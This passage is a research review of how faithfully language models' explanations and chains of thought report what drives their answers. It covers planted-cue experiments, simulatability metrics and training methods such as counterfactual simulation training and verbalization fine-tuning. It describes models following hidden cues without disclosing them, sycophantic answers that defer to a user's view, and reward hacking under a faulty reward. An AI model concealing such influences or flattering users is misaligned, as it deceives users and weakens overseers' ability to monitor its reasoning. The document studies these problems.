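The simplest related question is the same question without a cue that might have swayed the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted such cues in prompts, for example by suggesting an answer. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. Someone who trusted such a chain of thought would expect the same answer without the cue, and would often be wrong.

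*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Newer results look better. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested, which happened 10,276 times. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

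This is not clear evidence of progress, because DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the new experiment, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed. The choice of judge greatly affects the score. When a hint attributed the answer to a professor, one automatic procedure found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases and another in 53.9%. The first accepted almost any mention of the professor, while the second checked whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion.

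Acknowledgments of the hint were also much rarer in the final answers, which are what most users read, than in the chains of thought. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers intervened more directly by inserting text into a model's reasoning and later asking it to explain its answer. The inserted text reliably changed the answers, but models rarely mentioned it in their explanations. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible insertions fairly often, but extreme ones only 17.9% of the time.

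Planted cues are useful because the experimenter knows one thing that affected the answer. But they work only on models that are influenced by them, and Mayne and colleagues argue that the test will stop being informative as models learn to resist the cues. An explanation can also correctly report a cue's influence and still misdescribe everything else that affected the answer.

### Simulation precision and generality

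In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) were the first to use related questions to evaluate free-text explanations. They wanted to avoid leakage and to spare people from reading a new explanation for every input.

In one example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. This explanation is factually reasonable and implies that pork belly is hard to find there too. But when asked about pork belly, GPT-4 said it was not hard to find.

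To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions, ten for each explanation in the main task. Annotators then decided what answer to each one the explanation implied, if any. Let C* be the set of questions for which it implied an answer. *Simulation precision* is the share of C* on which the model actually gave the implied answer. *Simulation generality* is

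1 − (average similarity between two questions in C*).

If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. The other four questions don't affect precision. Generality is meant to reward broader explanations, but it measures how varied the questions in C* are, not how many there are. An explanation that covers two very different questions can therefore score higher on generality than one that covers ten similar questions.

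On the yes/no questions of StrategyQA, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored about 77% either way. These scores are hard to interpret because a coin flip would get 50%, and Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation. To check that the measure detects bad explanations, they forced the model to defend the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

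Their most important finding was that precision was almost uncorrelated with plausibility. People rated four explanations of each answer for factual correctness and coherence, and the correlation between these ratings and precision was 0.012. Two people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at 0.388, so the ratings were noisy but not meaningless. Precision is also noisy, since it is estimated from about six questions per explanation, but a strong relationship would probably still have shown up. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

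*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found a similar conflict when models wrote the related inputs themselves, by editing a text so that their own decision would change. Larger models were better at this. When models were asked to work from a rationale, their edits were smaller and agreed better with human explanations, but changed the model's decision less often.

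### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison. Their observer, itself a language model, knows the model's original answer and predicts its answer to a related question, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

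For the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, explanations raised prediction accuracy from 71.18% to 81.44%. The gain was 10.26 points out of a possible 28.82, so NSG was 35.6%. An NSG of 100% would mean that the explanations removed every error, and a negative NSG would mean that they lowered accuracy.

In the test, the model had to choose between two answers to questions about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, personal income, the results of a bank's marketing, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. For all but the car dilemmas, Mayne and colleagues took real records, grouped numbers into ranges such as "between 40 and 50 years old", and paired each record with others that differed in at most two features. For the car dilemmas, they generated scenarios and varied how many people of each kind were involved.

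Using real records avoids impossible cases, which a sensible decision rule doesn't need to cover. An earlier method that changed one feature at a time produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. Allowing two changes also tests whether an explanation captures how features combine.

The table shows six of the 18 models. Accuracy is the average for five observers, and "all misled" is the share of cases in which all five predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

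| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped predict every model's answers, but they helped least for the smallest models. Above a modest size, NSG did not clearly depend on a model's capability, and a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest score, 36.5%.

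NSG should not be used to rank models by honesty. Observers who saw explanations predicted Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 32B about equally well, but Claude's NSG was seven points lower because Claude was easier to predict without them.

Mean NSG also varied widely between subjects, from 42.8% for diabetes to only 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that the car should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle and would again kill the men.

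That explanation was misleading, but "all misled" is a slightly loose description of the last column. The measure includes every case in which all five observers were wrong with the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. Some errors are also unavoidable because the models don't always answer the same question the same way. An observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would still reach an NSG of only 77.8%.

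It is also not entirely clear why the explanations helped. When the model's answer stayed the same, the five observers wrongly predicted a change between 17% and 39% of the time without explanations, and between 12% and 20% of the time with them. A good account of the model's criteria would reduce these errors, but so might any confident argument for the original answer.

### A model's own explanation against another model's

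Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible argument would be as useful for predicting a model's answers as the model's own explanation. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each company's family and took the replacements from other families.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Difference |
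|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

In every family, observers predicted a model's answers better from its own explanation than from another model's, and the differences were statistically significant. But the other model's explanation still produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of what the observers learned was therefore a reasonable argument for the answer, which any good model could have supplied.

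One example suggests what makes up the remainder. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been at the company for less than two years, while Claude's focused on her low pay and junior position given her age and education. In the related question, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years, and GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay. All five observers predicted this answer correctly after reading GPT-5.2's explanation, but incorrectly after reading Claude's.

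Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to how they decide. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-5.2 could generally give more weight to length of service than Claude does, both when it decides and when it writes about such decisions. Its explanation would then help more in predicting its answers, even if it had no access to the computation behind this particular answer. The replacement models had no chance to learn GPT-5.2's tendencies, since they shared only one answer with it.

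In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each on data about itself and, in a separate run, on the same kind of data about the other. The outsider predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The models answered yes or no rather than writing explanations, so the result doesn't refute the earlier one, but it does suggest that an outsider can learn much of this self-knowledge from a model's behaviour.

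### People gain confidence more than accuracy

All the observers in the NSG experiments were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared models with people as observers. The researchers again used StrategyQA and altered its questions by swapping a word for a near-synonym, changing "some" to "most", adding background facts, or reversing an assumption. One original question is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. In the altered version, the Oscars have been reshaped to the size and weight of pins.

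Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, a weaker observer, by about 30 percentage points on average, and that of GPT-4.1, a stronger one, by about 15. The 28 human participants improved only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 (100 for each type of question). Even that small gain is uncertain, because participants were seeing the questions for the second time when they received the explanations.

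The gap between models and people comes partly from the scoring. The models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people had to choose. The models declined less often when they had explanations. In one typical condition, explanations raised the share of questions GPT-4.1 guessed on from 76.8% to 91.9%, but its accuracy on those guesses rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%. Its overall accuracy rose 15 points, from 66.0% to 80.9%. If it had flipped a coin instead of declining, its expected accuracy would have risen about 7 points, from 77.6% to 85.0%.

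People's confidence changed much more than their accuracy, rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, and concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous. The researchers cite this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone to abandon a correct prediction. Explanations that are plausible but imprecise are a practical problem, because a user who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate will rely on the model when they shouldn't.

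The results also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. GPT-4's chains of thought improved GPT-4.1's predictions by 19 points when the altered question reversed an assumption, but by only one point when it added background facts. In the second case, GPT-4.1 was already right 82% of the time without them, which left little room for improvement. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look useful or almost useless by choosing different questions.

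### Selected sentences and step-by-step reasoning

The explanation's form matters too. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared written explanations with a modern version of word selection. Models answered questions about a short passage, and a separate method altered parts of the passage to find which ones most affected the answer. A template then turned the result into a statement that the model mainly relied on a particular sentence or word.

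GPT-5 mini then predicted the model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
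| Influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential parts, reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Rewording the evidence made it more fluent but much less useful, another sign that readable explanations can be uninformative. Single words gave the observer almost no help, so the kind of explanation early systems were trained to produce works poorly for predicting answers to new questions.

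The chain of thought's large advantage conflicts with the other studies. In the pragmatic-alteration experiments, reasoning before the answer and explaining it afterwards worked about equally well. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more predictive than the models' chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

The results probably differ because the observer needs to know different things in different tasks. In the medical and employment tasks, the observer needs to know which features affect the model's decisions, and a short explanation can name them. In the passage task, the new question may be about a different fact, so knowing the model's criteria for the first answer hardly helps. A chain of thought that goes through the passage may happen to cover that fact.

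In one printed example, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought includes a remark that the passage doesn't mention such an office. This all but reveals that the model will decline to answer, so an observer can predict the response without a theory of how the model decides. This is a form of leakage, although the leaked answer is to the new question rather than the original one.

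Hong and Roth also gave the observer one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage that helped predict any model's answers. This agrees with the results from swapped explanations in the medical and employment tasks, where an even larger share of the benefit was not specific to one model.

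### Surprising behaviour in real conversations

Explanations are most useful when a model does something surprising. Karvonen and colleagues searched real conversations for behaviour that a language model flagged as unexpected, then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers. It gave the range of the function's output as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11, and it made mistakes about the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts.

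An observer in this test reads the conversation and judges whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counts as having an effect if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change is 15 points or less. The ineffective edits are plausible because the investigating model selected them for testing. Some observers could also consult one of three tools that describe the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. None of the tools made predictions more accurate than the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

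This result is about the tools, not the explanations models write about themselves, so it doesn't contradict the positive NSG results. The cases are also much harder than those in the NSG experiments. Anyone can guess that pay and length of service affect whether an employee leaves, and an explanation based on such common sense will often predict the model's answers. Common sense is a poor guide to behaviour that surprised even the investigator, so an explanation would have to contain information specific to the model. A model's own explanations have only a small advantage over another model's, which suggests that they contain little such information, so the NSG gains may not carry over to surprising behaviour.

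### Prediction without causes

An explanation can predict a model's answers well and still give the wrong reason. Suppose a model predicts whether employees will leave from their salary alone, but its explanations always cite seniority. Senior employees nearly always earn more, so an observer who follows the explanations will usually predict the model's answers correctly. Records of executives on very low pay would expose the error, but Mayne and colleagues give this combination as an example of the unrealistic cases their method avoids. Drawing related inputs from real data makes the test fairer, but it also preserves the correlations that allow a wrong explanation to succeed. Edits that change one thing at a time, like renaming the inputs of a function, are better at separating causes, but they produce some odd inputs.

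Even a completely faithful explanation may not let an observer predict the answer to a related question. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea compares their weights. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The observer can't predict the model's answer without knowing what weight it would give for a dollar bill.

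The score also depends on what the observer can work out alone. In the NSG experiments, the weakest observer improved from 65.0% to 76.9% and the strongest from 79.4% to 84.2%. The weakest observer gained 34% of the maximum possible improvement and the strongest only 23%, so dividing by the room for improvement does not remove the difference. The strongest observer predicted fewer cases, so the two figures are not perfectly comparable, but the same pattern appeared with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. An NSG of 30% for one observer is therefore little guide to how much the same explanations would help a more capable model, or a person.

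## Training explanations to predict answers to related questions

Rewarding explanations for helping an observer predict the answer to a related question should avoid the simplest kind of leakage, since restating the original decision earns no reward. Hase and Potts (2026) built a training method for chains of thought on this idea in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Peter Hase also led the earlier work on leakage-adjusted simulatability, in which the reconstructor predicted the original decision.

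### From pairs of questions to training examples

Each training example starts with a pair of two-option multiple-choice questions. In the simpler setting, a program inserts a cue into a question, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The related question is the same one without the cue. Hase and Potts trained on six kinds of cue and kept six others for testing. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, the training cues changed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B's answers 35% of the time, and the test cues changed them 16% of the time.

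In the general setting, a language model writes a new question on the same topic, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a different substance. Hase and Potts look for new questions to which the explainer and the reconstructor give different answers. If the reconstructor just solves such a question itself, it will fail to predict the explainer's answer, so it has to use the explainer's chain of thought.

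The explainer then answers both questions, writing a chain of thought each time. The reconstructor, which Hase and Potts call a simulator or monitor, is a frozen language model. It reads the original question, the explainer's chain of thought and answer to that question, and the related question, then predicts the explainer's answer to the related question. If the prediction is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful.

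If the reconstructor's prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the explainer rewrites the chain. The copy is given the reasoning and answers for both questions, and has ten attempts to write a chain that keeps the original answer and leads the reconstructor to the right prediction. Rewriting nearly always succeeds for cues, but at best 70% to 80% of the time for general questions, so for those the explainer also writes 16 chains per question instead of one.

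Finally, the explainer trains on both the successful chains and the failed ones. Let r⁺ and y⁺ be the reasoning and answer in a good example, and r⁻ and y⁻ those in a bad one. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero, the loss is

−R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x)).

The first term makes the good chain more likely, and the second makes the bad one less likely. R is a weight that depends on how much the chain helped or hurt the reconstructor. Hase and Potts also train the explainer on some of its own answers to the related questions so that those answers don't drift. The process repeats for up to six rounds.

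### What the chain adds to the answer

To check whether the chain of thought was useful, Hase and Potts run the reconstructor a second time without it. This *outcome-only simulator* still receives both questions and the original answer, so any difference between the two predictions comes from the text of the chain. Hong and Roth and Mayne et al. used the same comparison to evaluate untrained explanations.

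Chains that correct a wrong prediction or spoil a right one get a weight of 5 in the loss.

The baseline also helps identify gains that don't come from better explanations. Suppose the reconstructor is right on 70 of 100 questions without the chain and 72 with it. After training, it is right on 73 without the chain and 75 with it. Its accuracy has risen by three points, but the chain still adds only two, so the explainer's answers have become easier to guess without its explanations becoming more informative.

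As a side effect, the extra weight can encourage the explainer to follow cues. Without the chain, the reconstructor rarely predicts that a cue changed the answer, so most of its errors are cases where one did. The good examples with extra weight are therefore mostly ones in which the explainer followed a cue and reported doing so, and training on them encourages both behaviors. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large enough models. That influence can rise with a higher weight and fall with a lower one.

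### The donut

One test question comes from a Reddit post. A woman ate the last donut, even though her husband had said he would have it in the morning, and then teased him about it. The user asks GPT-OSS-120B whether this was morally unacceptable and adds that they think the answer is no. The model answers "no" with this remark in the prompt and "yes" without it.

Before training, the model wrote in its chain of thought that taking the donut was rude but minor, so a reader would expect the same answer without the user's remark. After training, it wrote that the act showed disregard for the husband's expectations and that it would answer "yes". It then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered "no". The reconstructor could now predict that the model would answer "yes" without the remark.

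Hase and Potts describe the earlier chain as not mentioning the user's opinion, but the printed text does include the user's view that the answer is no. It gives no sign that this view affected the decision. A keyword search would have counted the mention as an acknowledgment, but the reconstruction test correctly failed the chain.

The trained model is just as sycophantic as before, since it still gives the answer the user wanted. Hase and Potts intended this. Their reward depends on whether the chain reveals the evidence a model relies on, not on which evidence that is. In another example, a planted comment marks the wrong answer to a physics question as correct. The trained model works out the right answer, writes that the comment "seems wrong physically", and gives the wrong answer anyway.

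### Large gains for inserted cues

If cues change 35% of the answers, a reconstructor that never predicts a change will be right 65% of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts therefore use the *G-mean* in place of accuracy:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate)).

Recall is the share of cue-induced changes that the reconstructor predicts, and the false positive rate is the share of unaffected answers that it wrongly predicts will change. A reconstructor that never predicts a change has a recall of 0 and therefore a G-mean of 0.

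On SNLI, training GPT-OSS-120B raised recall from 12% to 87% while false positives stayed under 3%. If the false positive rate was 3% both before and after training, the G-mean rose from about 34% (√(0.12 × 0.97)) to about 92% (√(0.87 × 0.97)).

That is a gain of 58 points, more than the 31 to 48 points reported in the paper across four datasets: SNLI, two sets of moral questions and a set of legal ones. The recall figures and the G-means may come from different runs or be averaged differently. The improvement is large by either measure, and it came from the chains of thought, since the outcome-only baseline hardly moved.

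The effect also carried over to new subjects. Hase and Potts trained the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU questions with cues, then tested it on three other datasets.

| Dataset | G-mean before | G-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (used in training) | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| ARC (school science) | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgments) | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 24.7% | 71.8% |

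Asking for faithful reasoning worked much less well than training for it. The best prompt told Alibaba's Qwen3-235B that a simulator would try to predict its answers to altered questions. This raised the model's G-mean by 11 points, compared with 36 for training. Accuracy usually fell by only 1 to 2 points.

Training helped little with cues that argue *against* an answer. When Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on such cues, for example a comment marking one option as incorrect, its G-mean on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%. With cues in favour of an answer, it rose from 34% to 72%. The two types changed the model's answers about equally often (18% and 22%), so weak cues don't explain the difference.

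Hase and Potts suggest that language models handle negation badly. But the questions had only two options, so marking one incorrect is logically the same as marking the other correct. The model also performed perfectly on its training examples, so it had apparently learned those without learning to recognize when such a cue had changed its answer to a new question.

### Small gains for general questions

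For general related questions, the reconstructor's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the everyday moral judgments and the legal questions, the gain came from changes in the explainer's answers rather than from better chains of thought. The outcome-only baseline also improved on those two datasets, as in the example with 70 and 73 correct predictions.

On the other two datasets, the chains became more informative. Their contribution to accuracy rose from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about whether an excuse or a claim is reasonable. These gains are statistically reliable but tiny, with the SNLI gain amounting to about one more correct prediction per 110 questions. On MMLU, accuracy fell slightly.

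In one example where training improved the chain, the explainer has to decide whether a man with a backpack who is looking at white objects on the ground must be hiking. It answers no, and its original chain gives the reason that he might be on a street. The related question puts him on a mountain trail. From that chain, the reconstructor reasonably predicts that the answer will change, but the explainer still answers no. After training, the chain instead gives the reason that he could just be standing there, which also applies on a trail.

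Training on cues did not improve predictions for general questions, nor did training on general questions improve predictions for cues. A further experiment suggests one reason. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original question to the related one, so the explainer had to say in advance how a cue it hadn't seen would affect it. The trained model guessed which cue would appear. If it wrote about a planted answer key and the related question quoted a professor, the chain was useless. General questions pose a similar problem because they can change almost anything, so the explainer doesn't know which of its criteria the reconstructor will need.

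Karvonen and colleagues cite the contrast between 35 points and 2 as evidence that results with planted cues can overstate how well a method works in general. The criticism is fair, but the two numbers come from different measures. A 75-point rise in recall adds about 26 points to accuracy if cues change 35% of the answers, and 12 points if they change 16%. The gap is smaller but still wide when both results are measured in the same units.

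### Rewriting and reinforcement learning

Hase and Potts also tried the reward without rewriting. In this version, GPT-OSS-120B wrote eight chains for each question with a cue and trained on the ones that succeeded or failed.

| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a G-mean of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| G-mean on new kinds of cue | 81% | About 67% |
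| Average length of chain (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

The comparison used a reconstructor that reasons before it predicts, which favors reinforcement learning. With most other reconstructors, including the default, reinforcement learning alone gave very weak results.

The model's chains of thought grew longer, probably because longer chains mentioned the cue more often, so selecting the successful ones also selected for length. When almost none of a model's chains include a statement that it followed a cue, reinforcement learning has little to select from, but a rewriter can add that statement every time.

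Both versions optimized the same reward, so much of the 14-point difference on new cues must come from the text the rewriter supplied. Still, reinforcement learning alone eventually reached a high score on the training cues, which indicates that the reward can produce disclosure without that text.

### Verbalization fine-tuning

*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the closest earlier method, *verbalization fine-tuning* (VFT), which also relied on rewriting but had no reconstructor. In VFT, a language model looks for chains of thought that followed a cue without disclosing it. Another model edits them to state that the cue was responsible, and the explainer trains on the edited text. A judge decides whether each chain presents the cue as a significant reason for the answer, but doesn't have to predict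 what the answer would have been without the cue.

Turpin and colleagues designed VFT to prepare models for later training that might go wrong. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to acknowledge two kinds of cue, then applied reinforcement learning with a faulty reward for wrong answers suggested by cues. By the end, every version of the model followed the cues almost all the time. The table gives averages for five kinds of cue that VFT had not covered.

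| Preparation | Acknowledged, before faulty reward | Acknowledged, after | Followed a cue without saying so, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% |

The rise from 43% to 94% is striking because the faulty reward gave no credit for acknowledgments. Turpin and colleagues think that a model that already tends to mention cues can more easily exploit them openly. But the acknowledgments became less informative. Before the faulty reward, most gave both the cued answer and the one that the reasoning supported. Afterwards, many only noted a hint that the answer was C. On questions with four options, a reader can tell from this that the answer might change without the hint, but not what it would change to.

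The model also began to acknowledge cues almost every time, whether or not they had made a difference. The reward always favored following the cue, so constant acknowledgment was not penalized. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the true negative rate, peaked at 77% during reinforcement learning and then fell to 57%, where 50% is chance.

Hase and Potts compared the two methods on MMLU and found that their own raised G-mean by 27 points, while VFT raised it by 5. Their method had higher recall and fewer false positives. But G-mean measures the kind of prediction their method trains for. The comparison also appears to cover only the fine-tuning step, and VFT's best results came after later reinforcement learning.

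### Leakage or disclosure?

The new reward gives no credit for restating the original answer, but a chain can still contain the answer to the *related* question. For example, the trained chain about the donut includes the statement that the model would answer "yes". The table shows how a reconstructor might respond to five invented chains for that question when it has to predict the answer without the user's remark.

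| Chain of thought | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is no." | No | Wrong |
| "Taking a donut is a minor matter." | No | Wrong |
| "I would otherwise say yes." | Yes | Right |
| "I am only following your opinion." | Yes | Right |
| "I would say yes, but I am following your opinion." | Yes | Right |

The third chain plainly leaks the answer to the reconstructor, without saying what changed it or why the act was wrong. Yet it earns the same reward as the fifth, which states the cause. A reward for mentioning the cause directly, like that of Cheah and colleagues, would distinguish the two.

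Even so, this leak is much more useful than the ones that spoiled earlier methods. A user can see the original decision, but not the answer the model would have given without the remark. A user who learns that this answer was "yes" also learns that the remark changed the result, which is what someone checking a model for sycophancy wants to know. With inserted cues, leaking the second answer is nearly the same as admitting the cue's influence, because the cue is the only difference between the two questions.

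The target still contains very little information. With two options, the explanation only has to convey whether the cue changed the answer, which is at most 0.93 bits if cues change 35% of answers and 0.63 bits if they change 16%. A code could convey this, though one is unlikely to arise when the reconstructor is frozen and the rewriter has no incentive to create one. But the reasons given for the uncued answer can be incomplete or wrong without lowering the reward.

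Leakage is less desirable for general questions. In one example, a parent says they won't take their son camping this year because he knows how to swim, and the explainer judges this a bad reason. In the related question, the reason is that he can't swim, and the explainer judges that a bad reason too. After training, the chain for the original question includes the remark that "lacking that skill would not be a prerequisite for attending". The remark is clumsy and hardly relevant to a boy who can swim, but it nearly answers the related question. The rewriter's instructions let it add facts relevant to the related question, so the explainer may have learned to cover likely follow-ups as well as to state its criteria.

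### Self-knowledge or a form of words?

When a cue has changed the answer, the rewriter's instructions require a new chain that begins with strong support for the uncued answer, states that the model will change its answer because of the cue, and ends with the cued answer. The donut chain follows this pattern. So does a chain by Qwen3-235B on a legal question about arson, which argues for one answer and then defers to a Stanford biologist who prefers the other. The wording of these admissions is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about itself.

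But wording alone can't explain the scores. A model that always reported following the cue would have 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate, so its G-mean would be 0. To score well, the trained model has to distinguish the cases where it followed the cue from those where it didn't, without seeing its answer to the uncued question. It does this well even for kinds of cue it wasn't trained on.

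The trained model can do this by first solving the question as if the cue weren't there, then deciding whether to defer to the cue. The first half of the chain effectively answers the related question, and the second half states what the model is about to do. Such a chain would be faithful, because the model would now be deciding in the way it describes. But training might have changed how the model decides, in which case the chain would not describe the process that led the original model to say "no" about the donut. The stable rate of cue influence is compatible with training having changed how the model decides or only how it explains its decisions.

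This explanation also fits the pattern of successes. A model can easily ignore a professor's opinion and solve the question that remains, but it would find it much harder to work through an unknown question about a different topic or a cue that hasn't appeared yet. The explanation fits the failure with discouraging cues less well, since a model could ignore those just as easily.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested more directly whether training of this kind teaches self-knowledge or imitation. They trained Qwen3-8B, without a reconstructor, to predict how its answer would change if a cue were removed, using labels from its behaviour before training. A KL penalty kept its ordinary answers close to the old ones, but some still changed, which made some of the old labels wrong for the trained model. When the old and new behaviour required different explanations,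 the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals.

The labels described only the old behaviour, so the model can't have been merely copying them. Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the old model better. Hase and Potts train on answers to the related questions for a similar stabilizing purpose, so their method may also teach some real self-knowledge, but they did not run this test.

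*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on whether admissions match what happens inside a model. It compared whether a chain of thought acknowledged an authority's opinion with the causal effect of the model's internal activations on the answer. The correlation was 0.006, but the experiment used only 30 cases selected for strong effects, and the paper rightly treats the result as inconclusive.

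Karvonen and colleagues used planted cues from Hase and Potts to test the models they had trained to predict the effects of edits. Training also improved predictions about these cues, although the training data had not targeted them. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing a cue would change its answer to an MMLU question, for a G-mean of about 10%. After training, its recall was 83% and its false positive rate 53%, for a G-mean of 62%.

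Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts as an outsider, reached 82%. The test was somewhat easier for it because the cues that made no difference tended to point to correct answers, which a strong model can recognize by solving the question. Still, the result fits their finding that an outsider can predict a model's behaviour as well as the model itself can.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write full explanations of their behaviour, by imitating explanations from an investigating model that had tested many edits. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at reporting when a cue had affected it rose from 59% to 68%, but the 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On behaviour from real conversations, the trained explanations helped weak reconstructors predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident and specific claims that were often wrong.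 This training did not use a reconstruction reward. But if the same explanation can help one reader and mislead another, a reward computed with a weak reconstructor could favour explanations that would make a stronger one less accurate.

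## Rewarding mention of the factors that changed a decision

Researchers can also train an explainer without a second model that makes predictions. They can change one thing in the input and reward the explanation for mentioning it only if the decision changes.

An example in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) shows why researchers have to run the model to find out which words affect its answer. Qwen2.5-72B was given a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, and had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It gave a probability of 99.8% that the text didn't settle the question. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave a probability of 93.8% that he was outdoors, which few people would have predicted. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it didn't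 mention "greyish".

### Influence and mention

Cheah and colleagues turned this kind of test into a training reward. Let I be 1 if inserting a piece of text changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. Let M be 1 if the explanation of the new decision mentions the inserted text, and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 when I = M and 0 otherwise.

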